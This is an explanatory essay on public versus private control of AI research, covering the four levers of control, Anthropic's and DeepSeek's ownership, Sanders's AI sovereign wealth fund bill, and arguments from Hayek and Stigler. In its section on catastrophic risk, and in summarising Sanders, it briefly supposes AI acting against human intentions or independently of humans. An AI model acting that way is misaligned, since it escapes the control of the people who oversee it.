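# Public and Private Control of AI Research: Effects on Bias and Catastrophic Risk

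## What public and private control of AI research mean, and who holds control now

Artificial intelligence (AI) research covers the design, training and testing of computer systems that can do things people use intelligence for, such as writing, programming and planning. Private companies do most of the research on the most capable systems. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China train many of the frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Politicians, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether private companies should do most of this work. Some think that public ownership, public money, public rules or public participation would make AI less biased and less likely to cause a catastrophe, while others expect them to make AI more biased and a catastrophe more likely.

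"Public control" can mean that a ministry owns a laboratory or that a regulator inspects someone else's, and the two may have different effects. Companies' desire for revenue and for releasing before a competitor may work against care, as may governments' concern with elections, military advantage and rivalry with other states. Bias and catastrophe are also different enough that a measure that reduces one may do nothing about the other.

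### Four levers of control

Control here means the power to decide what people research, build, release and use. There are four ways to exercise it, and people often treat them as one when they argue about AI.

Ownership is the most familiar form of control. Whoever owns a developer can normally appoint and replace the people who run it. A research council or investor that funds work can choose the topic, attach conditions and stop paying, sometimes without owning anything. Without taking ownership, a legislature or regulator can require tests before release, demand disclosure or forbid a sale. The remaining form of control is a formal say in decisions, which shareholders have through their votes. Ordinary people could have one through public participation, a structured role for people who are neither the developer's staff nor the government's experts.

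The phrase "going public" adds to the confusion. A company that goes public sells shares on a stock exchange. It then has more owners, but they are still private investors, and the state need not own any shares.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay, starts from a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models. The essay argues that what matters is who keeps a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final say, and that a government can gain much of this control without buying a share. It therefore considers nationalisation, the state taking ownership of a company, a poor name for what is at stake. It sketches a path in which a government first requires reporting and testing, then gains the authority to restrict risky releases. Next, the state draws the company into classified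 work and directs chips and electricity to it. A takeover comes last, if at all. The growth of state control short of full ownership is called soft nationalisation, and the US government moved some way in that direction in 2026. The path is one commentator's forecast, but even if it proves wrong, rules can give a government much of the control that people expect from ownership.

### Where real organisations sit

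The table places five arrangements on the four levers.

| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who pays | Who sets the rules | Who has a formal say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, part of a listed company | Shareholders of the parent company | The parent company, from its revenue | Governments where it operates | Shareholders |
| Anthropic, a listed public-benefit corporation | Founders, investors and anyone who buys its shares | Investors and customers | Governments where it operates, plus its own charter | Mainly the co-founders and a trust |
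| A university lab on a state grant | The university | The state | The state and the university | Mostly academics |
| Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory | The federal government | Taxpayers | The federal government | Officials; citizens only through elections |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up | Its founder and outside investors, some of them state-backed | The same founder and investors | The Chinese state | Mainly the founder |

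Calling a company "public" can leave it unclear who controls it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example. On 20 November 2026, it closed a stock-market offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Like OpenAI, it is also a public-benefit corporation. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes this as a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The form matters most when money and mission conflict. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to sell, because his offer was so far above the company's estimated worth. A public-benefit charter is meant to free directors from that obligation.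 But the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come if that benefit becomes expensive.

A member of the public who buys ordinary shares in Anthropic gets a financial stake but very little control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a commentary on the company's October filing, reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while a separate trust elects most of the board.

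University labs combine public and private control in a different way. The state may pay for the work while the university, which may itself be private, as Stanford is, owns the results. The lab may also run its experiments on chips rented from a company. National laboratories come closest to being fully public, but even they depend on private suppliers. Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that led the world's AI supercomputers in 2019, used 27,648 Nvidia chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). State ownership doesn't bring public participation either, since a citizen has about as little direct influence over Summit's workload as over Google's.

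DeepSeek is largely privately owned but publicly regulated. It took outside money for the first time in June 2026, raising around 50 billion yuan. According to sources cited in Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of that himself, which lets him keep directing the company. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the other backers included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. DeepSeek also needs the state's approval for some of its most important decisions. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) describes how DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Days earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI-related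 technologies. The controls concern the transfer of the underlying technology, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

The Cairo Review essay calls this relationship state steering. Beijing can steer companies through cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of compute (the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models). Officials also talk to companies directly. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

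The Chinese state also exerts control through investment. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data firm Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Those figures cover the whole market, not just AI. Stanford's AI Index estimates, as reported by Quartz, that government guidance funds have invested $184 billion in Chinese AI firms since 2000. The usual comparison of private investment, $285.9 billion in the United States against $12.4 billion in China, excludes that money.

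With this much leverage, Beijing could presumably take the companies over, but the Cairo Review essay argues that it has good reason not to. A takeover might drive away the best engineers and slow down experiments, which would destroy much of a company's value. According to the essay, formal seizure is likely only in exceptional conditions, such as a war, a serious accident, or a company that becomes indispensable and refuses guidance. The essay also warns that state guidance could become heavy enough to stifle the private initiative that Beijing relies on.

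### Bias and catastrophic risk

Bias means systematic, unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people or political views. For example, a model that scores job applications might give the same CV a lower score when the name on it is a woman's. Each case is small, but there may be millions of them. A researcher can measure the effect by changing only the name and scoring the CV again.

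Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether through accident, misuse or AI acting against human intentions. In a case of misuse, a model might guide someone with little training through the design of a dangerous pathogen. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that frontier models could make this easier by supplying know-how that people otherwise gain through long practice. Researchers can't measure catastrophic risk by counting past cases, since a single case would be a disaster, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as what a model can do in a controlled test or the history of other dangerous technologies. Evidence about bias is therefore often of little use in judging catastrophic risk, and vice versa.

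A single control measure can lower the risk of bias while raising the risk of catastrophe, or the reverse. If a rule obliged every developer to publish its training code and its model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does), outsiders could look for bias much more thoroughly. They could also remove the model's safeguards and adapt it for an attack, and no authority could recall the copies. If a government moved its most capable model into a secure facility, thieves and terrorists would have a harder time getting at it, but so would independent researchers who want to know how it treats minorities. Few people would be in a position to notice if officials tilted its political answers. The two dangers do not always trade off, since good testing before release could catch some problems of both kinds if the testers look for both.

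### Who holds control now

On ownership, the answer is companies, by a wide margin. Pilz and colleagues gathered public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. A system qualified if it used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it first ran. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Mixed projects make up the rest. (A private university counts as public in this scheme, so even the 15% is not all in state hands.)

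Over those years, the performance of leading public systems rose 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for leading company systems. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion.

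The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but Pilz and colleagues still regard the shift toward the private sector as robust. They argue persuasively that governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so most of the missing systems are probably private and the true shift may be larger. Newer figures also suggest growing private control. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

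AI developers can, however, use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Public bodies can rent chips too, so they have lost less access than their small share of ownership suggests, but like OpenAI and Anthropic they depend on private companies for it.

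The pattern is even stronger for the models themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities produced one, collaborations between industry and academia produced five, and other bodies produced two. Curators judge which models are notable, on grounds such as a technical advance, historical significance or heavy citation, so the list is not a complete count. The list also comes from Epoch AI, where several of Pilz's co-authors work, so the figures on chips and on models are less independent than they look. Still, a different choice of models would not close a gap of 87 to one.

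Academic institutions' share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023, according to a study by Besiroglu and colleagues cited by Pilz and colleagues. As late as 2019, the largest AI supercomputers belonged mainly to governments, which used them for many kinds of science. Then companies began to train models with commercial uses, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. Investors saw what these could do and paid for larger machines, which produced better models and attracted more users and investment. Universities could not keep up because renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than an academic group can afford, so academics often work on smaller and weaker models.

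The move into companies also reduced what outsiders can see. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size or training data size for several of the largest models. This makes it hard for outside researchers to reproduce results or check safety claims. Governments have the same difficulty unless they use their power to make rules. Figures on ownership don't measure this power, which lets even a state with no frontier model of its own decide whether a company may sell one.

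The four main positions on what to do about this are public ownership, meaning that public bodies build AI themselves; leaving companies free; keeping companies private but under public rules; and running a single state-led project. Supporters of these positions disagree about values and about questions of fact: whether the source of funding changes what researchers study, whether government systems are less biased than commercial ones, whether public participation changes how models behave, whether regulation shields established companies from newcomers, and whether state ownership or involvement has made AI and other dangerous technologies safer.

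## The case for public ownership and publicly built AI

The argument for public ownership has four steps. First, a company that releases a dangerous model would pay for only a small part of the damage. Second, the pursuit of profit draws research toward customers who can pay, and away from small or poor groups and from slow safety research. Third, public bodies answer to voters. Fourth, if public bodies owned or built the most capable AI, it should therefore be less biased and less likely to cause a catastrophe. The first two steps are fairly convincing. The other two are more doubtful, and a lot depends on the form of public ownership.

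### Why a company might take the risk

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. The textbook example is a factory whose owner gets the revenue while the neighbours breathe the smoke.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI company can earn 10 by releasing a model, but there is a 1% chance that the release leads to harm worth 10,000, perhaps because a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen. The company can lose at most 100, because that is all it owns, and once it is bankrupt the victims get nothing more. Its expected loss is therefore 1 (1% of 100), while society's is 100 (1% of 10,000). The company expects to come out 9 ahead, so it releases the model, even though society as a whole, counting the company's gain, expects to lose 90.

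Releasing the model pays for the company as long as the chance of disaster is below 10%, because 10% of 100 equals the 10 it earns. For society the cutoff is 0.1%. If the risk is between those figures, a company that cares only about money will release a model that society would be better off without, even if it knows the risk exactly. It will also skip precautions that are worthwhile for society. If tests that cost 5 would halve the 1% risk, they would save society 50 and the company only 0.5.

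Bias can work the same way. A firm that makes CV-screening software sells it to employers. A woman whose application gets a lower score because of bias isn't a customer and will probably never find out, so her loss doesn't appear in the firm's accounts unless she sues.

The example leaves out some things that favour the company. Users often gain more from a model than they pay for it. If the release were worth an extra 150 to them, society would gain 60 on balance, and blocking it would be a mistake. Executives also have more to lose than their company's money, since a large enough catastrophe could kill them and their families. But Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, observe that the heads of leading labs have repeatedly warned of catastrophic risks while developing the technology as fast as they can. Fear alone doesn't seem to hold them back. (An executive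 might reply that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a competitor.)

Even if the example is right, a law that made the company pay for more of the damage, or that forbade the release, would address the same gap without public ownership.

### What profit leaves out

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, point out in their paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that technology companies have spent billions of dollars choosing which videos and advertisements people see. Far less effort has gone into improving veterans' benefits, because it is less profitable.

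A government could pay companies to do the neglected work, as it already does in defence. Sitaraman and Pascal see defence contracting as a warning. Projects run late and over budget, and the government keeps hiring the same firms because it has few others to choose from. A government with its own engineers would have an alternative and could judge more accurately what companies offer.

They apply similar reasoning to safety research, which they call a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. If one company finds a reliable way to detect when a model is lying and publishes it, every competitor can use it. The company that paid for the work gets only part of the benefit, so it has reason to do less safety research than would be best for society. This argument is standard economics, but the paper's further claim that companies "dramatically" underinvest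 has thin support, since it relies on a 2024 news report about a single study.

The profit motive sometimes reduces bias, too. Women are about half of a chatbot's potential customers, and a company that treats them badly may lose business. The case for public AI is strongest for groups that are small or poor, and for people who, like the job applicant, aren't the customer.

### Whether governments have better incentives

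Sitaraman and Pascal expect public bodies to do better than private companies because they can be held to account by Congress, the courts, the press and political appointees who want to protect the president from a scandal. They would also prefer public employees to be the first to deal with a dangerously capable model. A government could keep such a model in a classified facility, would face less commercial pressure to release it, and has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

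But a government also bears only part of a worldwide harm. In the example above, suppose the decision belongs to a national government that cares about all its citizens but nobody else, and that they would suffer 5% of the harm. It counts a possible loss of 500 instead of 10,000. Its expected loss is 5, less than the gain of 10, so it releases the model as well. Its cutoff is a 2% chance of disaster, which is five times stricter than the company's but twenty times looser than the one that would be best for the world.

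Elections and rivals can raise the government's cutoff further. If half of the harm would come after the next election and officials ignore that half, the cutoff rises to 4%. If releasing first would also bring a military advantage worth 20, the gain is 30 and the cutoff becomes 12%, so the government would accept a risk that the company would refuse. Other invented numbers would give different results, but state ownership would close the gap completely only with a fairly special set of them. The safety record of publicly owned industries is better evidence of which effects are stronger in practice.

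Accountability to voters may do even less to reduce bias. A group too small to interest a company may also be too small to swing an election, and a majority of voters may not mind if a system treats a minority badly. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected citizens' data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI. Oversight would be harder at the classified facility, because journalists and most members of Congress wouldn't have access to its work. Theory alone can't show how biased government systems are in practice.

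### The public option and Apertus

The most modest form of public provision is a public option, an AI model or computing service that a public body builds or runs and offers alongside private ones. It doesn't require the government to take anything from private owners. Sitaraman and Pascal describe AI as a stack of four layers, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then data and models, and applications on top. They want the US government to build data centres, train models on computers it owns, organise public data for training and hire many more technical staff. They also want rules for private companies like those for railways and electricity suppliers.

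By their standard, existing American programmes are not fully public. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives academics computing time, depends on technology companies to donate much of it. A private contractor built and ran the Pentagon's shared AI platform, which uses private cloud services. The president requested $455 million for the Department of Energy's AI initiative for 2025, about a fifteenth of the estimated cost of xAI's Colossus supercomputer.

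In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download and use, including for business. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. The developers published the model's weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. They also left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

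Apertus is decent evidence for the second step of the argument, because a public developer included Romansh even though few companies would expect to make money from it. This doesn't show that Apertus is less biased, since a model can write good Romansh and still rate Romansh speakers lower as job applicants. Outsiders can check for such bias because they have the weights and can find out what went into the training.

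Apertus provides much less evidence about catastrophic risk, because it isn't a frontier model. Its developers trained the larger of its two versions, which has 70 billion parameters, on 4,096 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million similar chips, though that figure covers all the company's work, not a single training run. Researchers can study many safety problems on a model the size of Apertus, but not dangers that appear only in the most capable systems. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to have its own frontier models to study those dangers, which would cost far more.

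A public option also does not constrain private companies' decisions. The company in the example still earns 10 and still risks only 100, whatever a public laboratory does. If it lost customers to the public model, it might even hurry. The public laboratory could reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, by publishing safety research that companies adopt or by training people who can inspect those companies.

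### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, argues in the New York Times opinion piece *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should own a large share of the private AI companies. He argues that the public is owed this share because the companies trained their models on books, songs, computer code and conversations by millions of people, mostly without permission or payment. This fairness argument would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. Sanders also worries that AI could come to act independently of humans, with catastrophic consequences, and wants the public to be able to stop harmful decisions.

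On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) as Senate bill 4825. A sovereign wealth fund is a pot of investments that a state owns, such as Norway's, which holds the country's oil money. According to Sanders's own summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill would work like this:

- Any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would hand over 50% of its shares, once, as a tax. Revenue from data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics counts, as well as revenue from AI services.
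- Companies with both AI and non-AI businesses would have to separate them within 90 days, so that the public would get a share of the AI business only.
- The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, for direct payments to Americans and for things like health care, education and housing. It couldn't bail out AI companies.
- A commission of seven would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to one party.

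The commission would have a chair, a vice chair and one commissioner each to represent labour, the management of large funds, AI safety, privacy and public safety. The law would direct the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a first payment could exceed $1,000 per person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. The source of the cash is less clear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he concedes that many AI firms aren't yet profitable. Because the fund would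 own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

The commission's power over safety would come from its votes. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needs a majority, and it would need only a little support from other shareholders to pass one. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who decide. In his opinion piece, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each company's board, which would have brought it much closer to decisions about releases, but the summary of the bill mentions only voting shares.

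Special share classes could weaken the commission further. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, hold their narrow majority of votes through a single special share. If the tax took half of the ordinary shares but not the special share, the commission would have about a quarter of the votes on general matters, and the company's trust would still elect most of the board. The bill requires half of all equity "in exact proportion", which may mean that the founders would also have to give up half of their special votes, though courts might have to decide that.

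The commissioners' goals could also conflict. Delaying a risky model could serve public safety but hurt solvency, and delays would be unpopular if every American got a yearly payment from AI profits. The commission would face the general conflict between owning a company and regulating it. Bias isn't among its stated goals. A commissioner could probably address a biased hiring system under worker welfare, but a chatbot that slants its political answers would be harder to fit under any of the goals.

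According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors when Sanders unveiled it. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Trump's interest and OpenAI's 5%

President Trump and OpenAI have also talked about public stakes in AI companies, mainly as a way to share wealth. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that pieces of the companies could go to the American public, which would become "a partner". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Sanders that month. According to Cappelletti and Kim's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (2026), Altman said he too wanted the public to hold shares but couldn't support the 50% that Sanders's team had insisted on to give the public decision-making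 power.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company and had proposed that other AI firms do the same. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation, and said the plan might need an act of Congress. A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a government stake in Anthropic (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

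A shareholder with 5% of the votes can ask questions at the annual meeting but can't block much. Fortune reported in June that the White House hadn't said how it would use a stake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the money in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares toward Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported more than a year later that there was still no fund. Sanders told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2026) that people like Altman and Trump might hope to "buy off the public" with 5%.

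By 1 October, the US government had not taken a stake in any of the leading AI labs. In an interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalising them, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He then talked about how much money the Intel stake had made.

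The rights that come with a stake matter more than its size. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government received a golden share, a special share with veto rights. Deutscher notes that it lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions, and that nobody knows whether officials want something similar from AI companies. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over releasing any model that had failed a safety test, which could do more to reduce catastrophic risk than owning half of the ordinary shares.

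### Full nationalisation

Under full nationalisation the state would own the whole AI company, so it could replace the managers, cancel a release or order a year of safety tests. It could own several labs and keep them separate, so nationalisation doesn't have to mean a single national project.

Public ownership would be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and OpenAI and Anthropic were together valued at about $1.8 trillion in mid-2026. Sanders avoids this cost by making the transfer a tax, and a court case would probably depend on whether judges accept that description. Many of the engineers might also leave, as the Cairo Review essay warned in the case of China.

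Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the frontier labs, according to Fortune (2026). He said this to alarm other executives, and Trump's answer in October suggests the opposite.

### Which forms give control, and which give money

| Form | Power over safety decisions | Power over bias | Money for the public |
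|---|---|---|---|
| Public option | Full for the public model, none for private ones | Full for the public model, none for private ones | None directly |
| Sanders's fund | Indirect, through shareholder votes | Indirect, and not a stated goal | 5% of the fund's value a year, if dividends cover it |
| A 5% stake | Very little | Very little | 5% of any dividends, plus gains on the shares |
| Golden share | A veto over the decisions it lists | Only if it lists them | None |
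| Full nationalisation | Full | Full | All profits and all losses |

A government can also have power over safety without owning shares. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals. The government owned no part of either company. A 5% stake would add almost nothing to officials' existing power to stop a dangerous release, and it would give them a financial reason to use that power less often.

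In most rows of the table, officials would hold the power, and ordinary citizens would influence it only by voting every few years. Apertus is a partial exception, because a Romansh speaker who suspects that it treats her language group unfairly can download the model and test it without asking the Swiss government or anyone else.

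## The case for leaving AI development to private companies

Many opponents of public ownership expect state control to make AI worse. The week Sanders announced his bill, David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", warned that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government that had already begun. He told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency that they should worry even more about a central government AI, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). The same month, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published an essay against every form of state ownership, including the small stakes that Trump and OpenAI had discussed.

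Thierer accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to businesses generally, but he objects to some regulation as well as to public ownership. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he warned that overzealous European regulation and excessive state and local mandates were squeezing American developers. It isn't clear whether he would accept a safety rule for frontier models, since only a handful of companies build them and such a rule would single them out.

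The essay and the older economics behind it contain four arguments, about knowledge, capture, politics and diversity. Any one of them could be wrong without the others being wrong. AI companies add a fifth, about safety research.

### What competition discovers

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner can have most of the knowledge an economy needs, because millions of people each hold a little of it. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are sailing half-empty. Prices let people act on what others know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

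Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the translation of a 1968 lecture, adds that competition also reveals facts that nobody knew beforehand. A race would be pointless if everyone knew who would win. Nobody knows which way of building AI models will work best, so it may be better for several companies to risk their own money on different approaches than for officials to choose one. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms.

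American airlines illustrate this. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided who could fly which routes and what they could charge. Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the board in the late 1970s, wanted to give up this power. He said he could have gone on regulating if he had known the most efficient set of routes, but that it made no sense to leave the choice to "an ignorant person like me" (quoted in Rose, 2012, *After Airline Deregulation and Alfred E. Kahn*). Once airlines were free to choose, they reorganised their flights around hubs, central airports where passengers change planes. This let them fill larger planes and offer more destinations. Kahn admitted in *Surprises of Airline Deregulation* (1988) that he and his allies had not foreseen the move to hubs.

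Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, and much of what people need to know about AI safety is scientific. But he added that somebody still has to choose the experts. Choosing them is hard in AI, where leading researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

A bigger problem is that competition discovers only what customers will pay for. If users find a chatbot's tone irritating, the company will soon see its subscriptions fall, but it gets no such signal when the chatbot harms people who aren't customers. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1944) that the price system fails when an owner doesn't pay for the damage his property does to others, as with factory smoke, and that direct regulation then has to replace it. He considered bans on poisonous substances fully compatible with competition, as long as they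 affect all producers equally.

Trial and error also requires errors that people can survive and learn from. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, argues more generally that fast discovery doesn't prove the public is better off, because the consequences of innovation are unpredictable.

The knowledge argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a ministry that directs all AI research than to a rule that models must pass a safety test, against which it is weak. It hardly applies to the public option, because a public laboratory working beside private ones adds another competitor to the search.

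Hayek thought nobody could test his theory directly in the cases that matter, because an observer would already have to know everything there was to find to know how much competition had missed. He thought people could only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't. For AI, people can make a narrower comparison by looking at what public and private laboratories choose to study and what they find.

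### How a regulator comes to protect companies

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to oversee. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that this is normal. A company may gain millions from a favourable rule, while each voter loses a few dollars and has little reason to pay attention. Companies already in a market especially want rules that keep newcomers out. They often prefer such rules to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money.

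One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a new trunk airline, the kind that flies major interstate routes, since its creation in 1938. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, 79 airlines had applied since 1950, often offering lower fares. The GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* that travellers could have saved over a billion dollars a year if the regulated airlines had operated more like less regulated ones.

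In a passage that Thierer quotes, Kahn argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance has to rely on the existing companies to deliver it, and so comes to see their interest as the public's. Capture of this kind could happen without lobbying, even if every commissioner were honest.

I would be easy to imagine the same thing in AI.

An agency that licensed frontier models would depend on a few companies for access to the models, technical staff and the country's lead over China. It would hesitate to ruin one of them, and it might base its licence conditions on their existing procedures. New companies would then have to match those procedures before they had any revenue.

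Capture is not inevitable, though. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that businesses often fight regulation and lose, as many did over environmental rules. They also doubt Stigler's statistics. He found that states with shorter railway hauls set stricter weight limits for trucks, which he attributed to the railways' influence, because trucks competed with them mainly over short distances. But states with long hauls may have looser limits because they have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Stigler's theory also doesn't easily explain why Congress ended the CAB's control of fares and routes in 1978 and later abolished the board.

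The results for passengers were mostly good. In Econlib's *Airline Deregulation*, Kahn cites estimates that fares were 10 to 18% lower on average than they would have been under the old formulas. But the government kept regulating airline safety throughout, so this is evidence for removing control over prices and entry, and only weak evidence about removing safety rules.

Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, examined whether competition after airline deregulation made flying more dangerous. The accident rate per million flights was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before, roughly in line with the earlier trend. However, among 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986, those with lower profits tended to have more accidents the following year. A rise of five percentage points in an airline's operating margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15%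 fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and mid-sized airlines and may not hold for the largest. Competition can apparently put pressure on safety even when airlines are inspected.

Kahn answered that if airlines were cutting corners, the government should spend more on policing safety. For AI, this would mean letting anyone enter the market and inspecting everyone in it. That is closer to regulating private companies than to leaving them free.

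Even useful inspections can favour incumbents. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones. Data on market entry and compliance costs can help to show how much AI rules favour incumbents.

### Who decides what the models say

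Sacks's main fear is political. He predicted that a government AI would "curate reality", for example by rewriting history, enforcing ideological conformity and making public benefits depend on approved behaviour. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* raises a similar worry about partial government stakes in AI companies, because these companies increasingly shape what Americans read and believe.

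The argument assumes that an owner can influence a model's answers, that officials would want to, and that private owners would do less damage. The first is hardly in doubt, since developers decide how to train their models. Thierer supports the second with two recent American cases. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump.

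The steel case shows that officials use the powers a stake gives them, though it does not involve speech. The broadcasting case is closer to AI, but it also complicates Thierer's argument, because the government owned none of those broadcasters and Carr's leverage came from licensing. Private ownership of AI companies would not, by itself, prevent officials from influencing their models.

Private owners can impose their views too, and voters can't remove the founders of DeepSeek or Anthropic. Defenders of private control can reply that a customer who dislikes one company's answers can switch to another, and that no company can tax or imprison people. A private company can also resist the state, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of War.

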